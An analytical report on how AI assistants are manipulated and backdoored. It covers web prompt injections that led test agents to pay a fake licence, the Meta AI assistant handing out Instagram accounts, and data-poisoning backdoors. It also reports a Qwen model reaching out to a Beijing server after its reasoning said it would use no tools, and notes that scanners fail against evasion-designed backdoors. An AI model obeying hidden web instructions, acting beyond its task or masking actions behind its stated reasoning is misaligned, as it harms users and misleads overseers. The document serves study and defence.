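In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain argues that tricksters have always targeted search engines, but that search engines used to show people the page, whereas users of AI answers rarely follow the links. He also found AI answers that drew on a fake study posted by the maker of a medical product, and AI financial advice based on sponsored articles. He mentions an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product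 in a category cited a company's blog post that ranked that company first. Such a ranking is biased but not necessarily false, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud.

### How easily an invention gets into an answer

To find out how much effort manipulation takes, Germain wrote an article on his personal website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes, and within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. This shows that a chatbot can come across such a page without accepting its claim, though one silly claim is not enough to rank the assistants.

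Germain also invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for the subject while interviewing him for Scientific American, and Google's AI Overview named two of the imaginary officers.

The trick does not always work. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article claiming that she had won a later contest, but the chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his claim had more support online by then, partly because his own BBC article repeated it while explaining that it was false. If he is right, exposing a false claim can sometimes strengthen it, since a retrieval system may count the exposure as another page on the subject. By contrast, most chatbots stopped recommending the Apollo-9 after the broadcast. The chatbot companies may have corrected that answer by hand because it had embarrassed them in front of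 a national audience.

A more systematic test followed in October 2026, described in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026). Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but attempts on other topics mostly failed.

All the easy successes involved something that nobody else had written about, such as an invented wristband, contest or concept, so there were no honest sources to contradict the false ones. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University whom The Star interviewed, similarly expects manipulation to be easiest on niche topics, where a chatbot has little information to draw on. A shopper who asks about a popular phone is therefore probably safer than one who asks about an obscure supplement. The second stage of the Apollo-9 demonstration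 is the main evidence that more common kinds of product may also be vulnerable, because it involved health wristbands, which are not obscure.

### How often shoppers are shown risky sites

Demonstrations like these don't measure how often bad advice reaches ordinary shoppers. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in November on a study by the company Podqi that comes closer. Podqi asked three chatbots where-to-buy questions about 151 brands and checked whether the answers included sites that impersonated a retailer, used a defunct retailer's name or sold knock-offs.

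Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers.

Podqi measured how often people might see a dangerous link, but not why the chatbot chose it. Some of the sites may have been built to attract AI systems, and others may have appeared because they had already fooled an ordinary search engine. Questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to produce risky answers, so the percentages depend on the mix of questions and would not apply to shopping questions in general. Smaller brands fared worse than well-known ones, which again suggests that manipulation is easier where honest information is scarcer.

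### Searching the web for hidden instructions

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) looked for attempts on a much larger scale, using Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers first searched for phrases typical of indirect prompt injection, then had Gemini judge the intent behind each one, and checked the results by hand. The filtering was necessary because most initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted an injection to explain it.

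Many of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. Others were meant to make assistants promote one business over its competitors, and some of those appeared to come from automated marketing software. A small number were malicious. Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 one.

The 32% increase is in Google's malicious category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google puts promotional injections in a separate category and gives no trend for it, so the figure does not show a rise in shopping fraud. Google also does not publish the number of malicious cases, so the increase could be from a very small base. These attacks were low in quality. Many looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google saw few signs of the advanced techniques that security researchers had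 published in 2025.

The scan can miss manipulated product advice. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar ones. More importantly, Google searched for instructions addressed to AI systems, while the fake Apollo-9 reviews and the gummies claim only needed to state something false. Even if such a scan found no injections on the web, it could have missed most of the deception described here.

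### Two live scams and the question of losses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in early July 2026, describes two criminal campaigns aimed at AI agents. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a piece of software and used text hidden from human visitors to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site showed human developers the same payment options, so it could make money from either. Zscaler linked it to similar sites through ten software repositories belonging to the same culprit.

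The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. It used hidden text to tell AI systems that the fake site was the official one and should come first in answers about DeBank. This is closer to manipulated product advice, because the aim was to get an assistant to vouch for a fraudulent site.

Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent, which it ran with 26 models in an isolated environment. Four models made the licence payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older Llama models. The agent had no spending limit because Zscaler wanted to measure the worst case.

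Every model recognised the imitation DeBank site as fake when Zscaler also included the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An assistant that looks up a company's known address before judging a site would therefore be much more likely to detect a fake, at least one as simple as this.

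The websites were real, but the agent belonged to Zscaler and no real money was at risk, so Zscaler overstates these results when it calls them "measurable real-world impact".

Nobody has confirmed a loss through an AI agent in either campaign. The cryptocurrency wallet connected with the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the culprit may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, interprets the payments the same way. However, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry's text is AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not support this claim. Incident counts based on the database would therefore include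 a theft from users that may never have happened.

Losses could easily go unrecorded, since few people would report a missing $3 to the police, and a company might record it as a software cost. But the same is true of any small fraud, and the possibility of unrecorded losses is not evidence that agents have been paying.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

All the manipulation described so far came from outside the company that runs the assistant. Insiders have also changed assistants' instructions. The two clearest public examples, both in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved politics rather than products.

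In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, believing it would help. He said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

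On May 14, somebody changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI said the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Neowin notes that the person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, and that the company did not name them. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts and promising new controls on employees' edits.

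These accounts come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming individuals. Still, the incidents show that one person's edit can change what a widely used assistant tells the public, and the one in February did not prevent another in May.

The February change is the closer parallel to consumer fraud because it removed one kind of source on one subject, without making Grok invent anything. The same kind of edit could make an assistant hide a heater's recall notices while answering everything else normally. Users caught the February change because they could read the prompt, and they caught the May change because Grok was posting in public. A shop's assistant usually has a hidden prompt and talks to each customer in private, so a similar edit there could last much longer.

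### No case of altered parameters

In the cases here, the companies, reporters and criminals changed what an assistant read, what it might remember or what its operator told it. None of them altered a consumer assistant's parameters to make it give false information about products, as one would expect if culprits prefer the easiest method.

One would also expect this if altered models were in use and nobody had noticed. These investigations examined web pages, links, chatbots' answers and a published prompt, not the models' parameters.

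## Assistants that control accounts and access

When an assistant can reset passwords or open doors, a single wrong decision can let in an intruder, who may then lock out the rightful owner. This is harder to undo than a bad purchase, which a shopper can still return. Even a trick that rarely works is therefore a serious risk. One that works 1% of the time is a poor way to sell products, but an attacker who can try it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent and nothing limits them.

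False reports about account access also do more damage than false reports about purchases. Someone who receives the wrong heater can read the label. If a security assistant wrongly reports that nobody unusual has logged in, the company has no reason to look further, and the intruder has more time to read files or move money.

Authentication means checking who someone is, for example with a password, a face or a code sent to a phone. Authorisation means deciding what a person or program may do. A bank uses a password to authenticate a customer, and its rules authorise that customer to move money out of their own account but not a neighbour's. An attacker can fool an assistant about either, and may also be able to use the assistant's own permissions.

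### Glasses that fooled face recognition

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* how poisoned training data could defeat authentication. They imagined an office that uses face recognition instead of badges. An insider slips a few dozen mislabelled photos into the system's training data, and the system then mistakes anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses for an employee who can enter most rooms.

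The researchers trained a face-recognition model called DeepID on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. The planted images showed other people with the glasses digitally added, and were labeled with the name of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the model and couldn't see the rest of the training data.

With 57 planted images, the model identified about 90% of the test faces wearing the glasses as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary photos stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor, so a guard who tested the system with a different pair would have found nothing wrong. Five planted images were enough to get one particular photo accepted, rather than any face with the glasses, and this attack worked in all ten repetitions.

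The 57 poisoned images might be easier to find than one would expect from their share of the 600,000-image dataset, which is about one in 10,000. The average person in the dataset had roughly 470 images, so about a tenth of those under the target's name would be planted images showing other people's faces. Someone who looked through the target's photos would have a good chance of noticing them.

Chen and colleagues tried automated checks instead. Counting the images for each person didn't help, because the numbers already varied widely. Discarding the 5% of images that differed most from the average removed none of the planted ones in the two attacks they checked. The attack became harder when they took a model already trained on a large set of clean faces and retrained only its last layer. With sunglasses as the trigger, it still had a success rate of 86.3% with 115 planted images and 93.13%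 with 230.

The researchers also tested real glasses by photographing five people from five angles, in sunglasses and in reading glasses. The model's training images did not include the person being tested. With 40 planted images, the sunglasses worked in every photo of two of the people, but for the other three the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200. Reading glasses were less reliable. Still, an intruder who can turn their head and try again needs only one angle to work, and after 80 planted images, every person could pass as the target from at least one of the five.

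*Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on defences, later reproduced the backdoor and reported a 100% success rate for a sunglasses trigger and 97.8% accuracy on clean photos. It also used DeepID and YouTube faces, with the glasses added digitally, so it confirms the laboratory result but is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a camera at a real door. Speech experiments by Krčo and colleagues in 2026 went further in one respect, because the trigger was a person's natural voice and the attacker needed no accessory.

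An assistant can change an email address and tell a worried employee that everything is fine. A face recogniser can let in the wrong person, but it can't do either of those things because it is a classifier, which only sorts inputs into fixed categories, in this case names.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta extended its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and let it reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. By the end of May, people were using it to steal accounts. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that people shared instructions on Telegram for getting the assistant to add an attacker's email address to someone else's Instagram account. The attacker could then reset the password and lock out the owner.

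Meta's AI assistant did not require proof that the person making the request owned the Instagram account, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The assistant was authorized to change account details, and this authentication failure let attackers use that authority.

Intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics retailer Sephora lost control of its account around the same time. The White House case is the best known but the least certain, because Meta, which confirmed the hack, disputed that the intruders had used this method. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. On their Telegram channel, the hackers put the resale value of the names they had taken at more than half a million dollars.

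One reported total is 20,225 accounts. In early June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone declined to tell TechCrunch how many users the attackers had compromised. Meta was then sending security notices to people whose accounts attackers had targeted. If the total came from counting such notices, it could include failed attempts and overstate the number of accounts stolen.

It is also unclear when the takeovers stopped. Stone said on Monday, June 1, that Meta had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Neither report is conclusive, because some owners may have been slow to notice an earlier theft, and people who sell stolen usernames benefit from appearing to have a fresh supply.

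There is no evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in Meta's assistant. Nobody has reported poisoned training data, altered parameters or a hidden trigger, and what happened can be explained without them. The assistant was meant to change account details, and it did so for strangers who had simply read the instructions. Meta might have had to retrain or replace the model to remove a backdoor, but it could stop this kind of misuse by no longer letting the assistant add email addresses or by requiring an identity check first.

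Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that criminals can also trick human support staff into giving them access, and thieves used to obtain valuable usernames by bribing telephone company employees. The Next Web may therefore be too generous to people when it argues that a human support agent would have verified the person's identity. Scale is probably a bigger difference between human staff and assistants. A support worker might become suspicious after several similar requests and warn colleagues, whereas anyone who hears about a weakness in an assistant can exploit it until the company fixes it.

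Automation may also have made it harder to recover accounts. Users who had lost theirs told 404 Media they had no way to take the problem to a human.

The hackers said their method failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. This claim is more believable than most of theirs because they had little reason to understate what the method could do. It also suggests that an ordinary check outside the conversation with the assistant would have protected many of the victims.

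### Weaknesses in a retailer's shopping assistant

Shopping assistants can also create access problems. In July 2026, the security company Rein Security reported a chain of vulnerabilities in a major retailer's assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026), the chain could let attackers bypass security controls.

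Rein described vulnerabilities, not a model trained to act against its users. The researchers' finding concerns what an attacker could do, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the Instagram takeovers, in which people lost their accounts. But because the assistant belonged to a real retailer, the finding is stronger evidence about commercial products than most of the mock shops.

A chain of weaknesses like this is easy to underestimate because each one may look minor to a tester who examines it alone. The danger appears only when one leads to the next. But the retailer can break the whole chain by closing any one stage that the attacker needs.

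An assistant that gives product advice may also control access. A customer sees a chat window that recommends heaters, but the software behind it may be connected to orders, accounts and internal systems. A retailer that tests only the quality of the recommendations would miss the risk from those connections.

### The Qwen incident

The cause was fairly clear with Meta's assistant, but an incident in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone planted an agent's behaviour or the agent went wrong on its own.

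In a security test, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), instead of writing the rule, the model inspected the computer it was using, then tried to upload a test file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

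Just before this, the model's reasoning (the text it produces while working through a task) included a statement that it would not use any tools, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Whatever the cause, a company that supervises an agent by reading its reasoning would have seen a harmless plan just before the upload.

Cohere put the rate of this behaviour at fewer than one in 100,000 actions, though a service handling 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that when the company ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

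Cohere then looked for the trigger. It gave the model the beginning of the model's own command and had it complete the rest hundreds of times. Adding an option that saves a download to disk raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. The share pointing to hosts on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba service.

Critics objected that this technique steered the model towards the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. They have a point, since a half-written download command needs a web address to finish it. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without this help. That is the most important fact in its favour, but Cohere published the record of only one such attempt.

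The security company Check Point replayed the moment of the upload 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days after Cohere's announcement. According to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), the replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. If someone had trained the model to send files to one server in Beijing, that server should have come up much more often.

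Because each replay began with the model already partway through writing the command, the replays test where an upload would go but can't show how often the model starts one unasked. In another experiment, which started from an earlier point, Check Point found that swapping the order of two tool names changed how often the model wrote a particular network command. Small, incidental changes in wording can therefore affect what the model does next, so any single run is a poor guide to its purpose.

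Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, collects further observations and objections from VentureBeat and The Register. The table compares the main evidence with the two explanations.

| Observation | If someone planted the behaviour | If the agent was confused |
|---|---|---|
| The address was on Alibaba's cloud | Unsurprising if the culprit had storage there | Also unsurprising if the model had practised on machines that used that cloud |
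| The attempt was rare, and a second run was normal | Fits a trigger that was missing from the other runs | Fits an occasional slip |
| The reasoning ruled out using tools | Could be concealment | Could be a mismatch between a stated plan and the next action |
| The reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place | Serves no obvious purpose | Fits a model that had lost track of its task |
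| VentureBeat found no storage at the address | Odd, unless someone had deleted it since the test | Fits an invented address |
| The replays gave 52 destinations | Hard to square with one fixed destination | Fits a model filling in a plausible address |

On balance, the evidence favours confusion. Researchers cited by TechCrunch also thought messy training was a more likely explanation than espionage. One initial sceptic read the records Cohere released and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. This doesn't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

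Both companies have a stake in the answer. Cohere competes with Alibaba, sells its own models to governments, and has urged those governments to clarify their restrictions on Chinese AI. Cohere acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Alibaba had not responded publicly when the first reports appeared.

Better evidence is possible but expensive. When the objections appeared, nobody had tested other companies' models in the same way, so it was unclear whether the behaviour was unique to Qwen. Investigators could also run the full task many more times. At a rate of one upload attempt per 100,000 actions, they would need about a million actions to expect ten attempts, and ten might still not reveal a trigger. Alibaba's training records would probably be more informative, but only Alibaba can release them.

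Wes, who writes for the security newsletter AlphaHunt, recommends that companies using the model withhold broad authority from it until the investigation is complete, because an unsafe attempt is reason enough to do so. Blocking an agent's access to outside servers prevents it from sending files there, whether maliciously or by mistake.

### An assistant trained to hide a break-in

Researchers have shown that backdoored face-recognition classifiers can accept the wrong person, and criminals have persuaded a deployed assistant to hand over users' accounts. There is much less evidence for the more elaborate threat of an assistant trained to help an intruder and then tell investigators that nothing is wrong.

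The most closely related experiments involve theft. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes how the company fine-tuned a Qwen model to steal passwords and other login credentials when a hidden cue appeared. The model behaved normally without the cue. The cue was a routine office request, so an employee could have triggered the theft unknowingly.

Chaos Labs added the backdoor itself, so this demonstration doesn't show whether Alibaba planted anything in the model that Cohere tested. Like the poisoned coding agents that Microsoft described in November 2026, it shows only what someone who tampers with a model can make it do.

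To hide a theft of credentials after committing it, an assistant would have to mislead the staff investigating it, possibly over several days and in answer to questions that the attacker couldn't fully predict. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackdoorAgent* that a trigger introduced at one stage of an agent's work can persist through later stages and affect the final output. That makes lasting deception more plausible. But they also describe the existing research as fragmented, with studies typically analysing attacks separately.

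None of these experiments had an assistant answer a security team's questions about a real or simulated break-in. Success rates from trivia quizzes and mock shops are a poor guide to how that would turn out, because investigators ask follow-up questions and can compare the answers with other records. On Instagram, owners were locked out and strangers' images appeared on public accounts, so the assistant could not have hidden the thefts for long with a reassuring message. An intruder who quietly copied files would leave fewer signs, and the risk would be greatest at a company where only the assistant read the login records.

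An assistant might also miss a break-in through ordinary error, so staff could not tell from one missed break-in whether someone had tampered with it. The people investigating Qwen faced the same difficulty. Staff would learn more by giving the assistant records of other known break-ins and checking whether it reported those correctly.

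## How well tampering can be detected

Investigators who suspect tampering can examine a model's answers, its training data or its parameters, and researchers have tested ways of doing each since 2025. Several methods find most of the backdoors in the researchers' own test sets, but hardly any of those backdoors made a model tell plausible lies about a product, which is what a fraudster would want.

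### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

If each test question has probability p of containing the trigger, the probability that none of n independent questions contains it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 100,000 and n is 10,000, that is about 90%. At the same p, a developer would need about 300,000 questions to reduce the chance of missing the trigger to 5%.

Even this estimate is optimistic. Testers will almost never type a secret phrase by accident, so p is practically zero for that kind of trigger. Questions written by one team also tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 of them test less than 10,000 independent ones would. Reviewers also have to notice the false answers, and if they recognise only half of them, the chance that 10,000 questions reveal nothing rises from 90% to 95%.

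A backdoor is much more likely to be detected when its trigger is an everyday topic. If it affects one in 50 questions about heaters, a retailer that asks 200 such questions has about a 2% chance of missing it. But the retailer has to think to ask about heaters and know the right answers.

Standard safety tests can miss how dangerous a tampered model is if they don't use the system prompt from its training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that one altered version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 84% of harmful requests under the system prompt it was trained with, but only 10% under an ordinary one.

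### Why filters struggle with false answers

False answers are harder to filter than insults or bomb recipes, which can be recognised from their wording. A false answer about a date, or about whether a heater has been recalled, reads just like a true one, so a filter has to check it against the facts. Vaugrante and colleagues found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service tended to block training sets made up entirely of misleading answers on ideological subjects, but accepted such answers when most of the set was neutral and accurate.

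A provider could compare a customer's training answers with its own model's answers to the same questions. This might have worked in the trivia study, because the original models could answer most of the questions correctly and their answers would probably have differed from the false ones. But businesses often fine-tune a model to add information it lacks, such as this month's prices or the specifications of a new heater. Their honest examples would also differ from the original model's answers, or cover subjects on which it has none.

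### Agents that audit a fine-tuning job

Another approach is to have an AI agent investigate the whole fine-tuning job. Egler and colleagues built one on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training examples, get a summary of the full set, question the original and altered models side by side, test them for harmful answers and run code. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent audited eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The malicious training sets were hard to spot because each example looked harmless by itself. The table shows how many malicious fine-tuning jobs the agent caught with different tools, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

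| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard test for harmful answers | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The training data, questions, and a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these except the standard test, plus the summary and code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

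Questioning the model was nearly useless on its own because the agent didn't know what to ask. The training data gave it something to look for. In one case, the agent worked out a secret code from a few training examples and used it to get a harmful answer from the altered model.

The last row gives the study's main result, 56.2%, which its conclusion rounds down to 50%. With those tools, the agent could also find real but minor flaws in harmless models. It gave some of those models very high risk scores, so it caught few attacks when the researchers allowed no false alarms. With only the training data and questions, a supervising agent reviewing ten separate audits caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

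Even with a 1% false positive rate, most flags would probably be false alarms, because most fine-tuning jobs are presumably honest. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. An agent that catches 50% of attacks would find 5 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. With the unrounded detection rate of 56.2%, about 5.3% would be correct.

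In this example, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumed number of attacks. If 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, about 85% of flags would be right. Even with only 10 malicious jobs, the agent would help staff decide where to look, since they could examine 105 jobs instead of 10,000. But a provider that automatically banned every flagged customer would ban about 20 honest customers for each attacker, and half of the attackers would still get through.

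The false positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. If the true rate were 5%, the same 10,000 jobs would produce about 500 false alarms, and only 1% of flags would be correct. Auditing the flagged jobs again would remove some false alarms, but probably not all, because the agent may misjudge the same harmless data twice.

The main limitation for consumer fraud is that none of the eight attacks trained a model to give false answers on one subject. Egler and colleagues confirmed that each attack worked by checking whether the model would comply with harmful requests. An agent that tests whether a model will provide bomb recipes might rate an assistant that lies about heaters as safe. It might also flag honest models as dishonest. It gave high risk scores to a harmless model trained on data about proteins and disease because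 it misclassified the data as false medical information.

An audit with the simpler tools costs about $1, while the fine-tuning costs $120 on average, so price is not much of an obstacle to auditing. The researchers failed to distract the agent with misleading training data, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker could.

### Scanning a downloaded model

A developer who downloads an open-weight model usually has no training data to audit. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. Their employer, Microsoft, published a plain-language account of the three signs it relies on:

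- **Leaked training data.** A tampered model memorises its poisoned examples unusually well, and the right prompts can make it repeat them, often including the trigger.
- **Unusual processing.** When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the whole phrase.

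The third sign is less dependable than the others. In the smallest model the team examined, a single fragment of the trigger worked about half the time, but other models were harder to set off. In Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, near-matches to the trigger had no effect.

The scanner first prompts the model in 510 slightly different ways to make it leak training text. It then collects phrases that recur in the leaked text and scores them by how the model processes them. Finally, it adds each of the ten most suspicious phrases to ordinary questions and flags the model if any phrase sharply changes the answers.

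Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of the poisoned models and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 (88%) of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed hostile sentence. It also caught five of the six that wrote insecure code, although for one of them it found a phrase that activated the backdoor but looked nothing like the real trigger.

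The scanner flagged none of the clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, so a developer would have had no reason to check them again.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner can't examine models available only through a company's online service, and the team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

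A more important limitation for fraud is that the scanner's last step needs a way to measure bad behaviour, even though the scanner can run without anyone knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. To find a model that deceives users about heaters, somebody would have to add a measure that recognises false product advice, and would face the same problem as with a training-data filter.

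Backdoors triggered by a topic may also leave fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first sign on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the complete scanner, which uses more varied prompts and further steps. Still, an everyday shopping topic such as heaters would be even harder to pick out, because a clean model also writes about it.

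Others have tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues did this for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a particular year, and assumed the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a scanner that examines a model's parameters, without running the model, and picks out the piece of text most likely to belong to the trigger. It was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of 16 backdoors designed to evade it, and a backdoor could evade it without becoming less effective. Traces of the trigger remained in at least eight of the 16, so a better scanner might detect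 those backdoors. If a scanner hasn't been tested against backdoors designed to evade it, a high detection rate applies only to attackers who don't try to hide.

### Watching answers as the model writes them

A run-time detector checks each answer as the model produces it, so it can work without finding the trigger. ConfGuard, a detector by Wang and colleagues, uses the probability that a model assigns to each token it writes. This probability rises and falls in normal text because there are usually several reasonable ways to continue. A backdoored model that has learned to produce one particular sentence assigns a probability close to 100% to every token in it.

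A tampered model gives the attacker's sentence a very high probability because training repeats it so often. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the sentence and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary example only three times. ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 99%. When the count passes ten, it flags the answer and stops the model.

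Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three datasets and five kinds of trigger. On average, it caught between 94% and nearly 100% of backdoored answers, depending on the model and dataset. The average false positive rate varied much more, from 1.4% to 18.6%. The highest rate was for Qwen on a set of common-sense questions. The researchers suspect that Qwen was confident in its answers because its training data included similar questions.

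On the dataset of general conversations, the closest of the three to an assistant's normal work, the average false positive rate was between 3.8% and 6.0%. At 5%, a shop assistant that gives 100,000 answers a day would stop in the middle of about 5,000 harmless ones. Shop assistants might have a higher rate, since they often repeat fixed text, such as a returns policy, which a model can also write with great confidence.

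ConfGuard added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds, while CleanGen, a rival method, more than doubled it.

In all of these tests the backdoor produced a fixed piece of text: a command that downloads a malicious program, a hidden element of a web page, or a sentence recommending a website. The website recommendations are the closest to product promotion, and ConfGuard caught about 97% to 99% of them on the Llama model. But a model trained to favour one heater could do so in different words each time, leaving no repeated sentence to detect. The experiments also poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than many attacks need. With fewer poisoned examples, the model might write the attacker's sentence less confidently.

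### Asking the model what it has learned

The easiest test is to ask the model whether it behaves oddly. In a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to take risks or write insecure code could describe those tendencies, although their training data never described them. Vaugrante and colleagues tried this on their selectively deceptive models the same year, but it didn't work.

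Some of the same team later had more success in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The altered models rated themselves as much more harmful than the originals did. Across 15 original, altered and corrected models, the self-ratings largely tracked the models' actual harmfulness (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match).

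This is consistent with the earlier failure. All the trivia answers in the new training set were false, and the resulting models were harmful on many subjects, so "harmful" described their general behaviour fairly. A model that lies only about heaters could truthfully describe itself as mostly honest. Also, no attacker in the experiment tried to stop the models from describing themselves as harmful.

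Self-ratings were less reliable after the team tried to repair the models with correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the repaired trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on average. Their measured harmfulness, based on the worst of ten replies to each prompt, was still 0.43, mainly because the two smaller models had not fully recovered. An operator who relied on the self-ratings might have returned the models to service too early. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also warns against relying on self-reports alone, because they can differ from behaviour depending on the fine-tuning subject.

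Naming a trigger is harder for a model than describing a general tendency. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two poisoned models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to name their own triggers, and both scored zero. Training had taught them that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, and models that learn a connection in one direction often can't state it in reverse.

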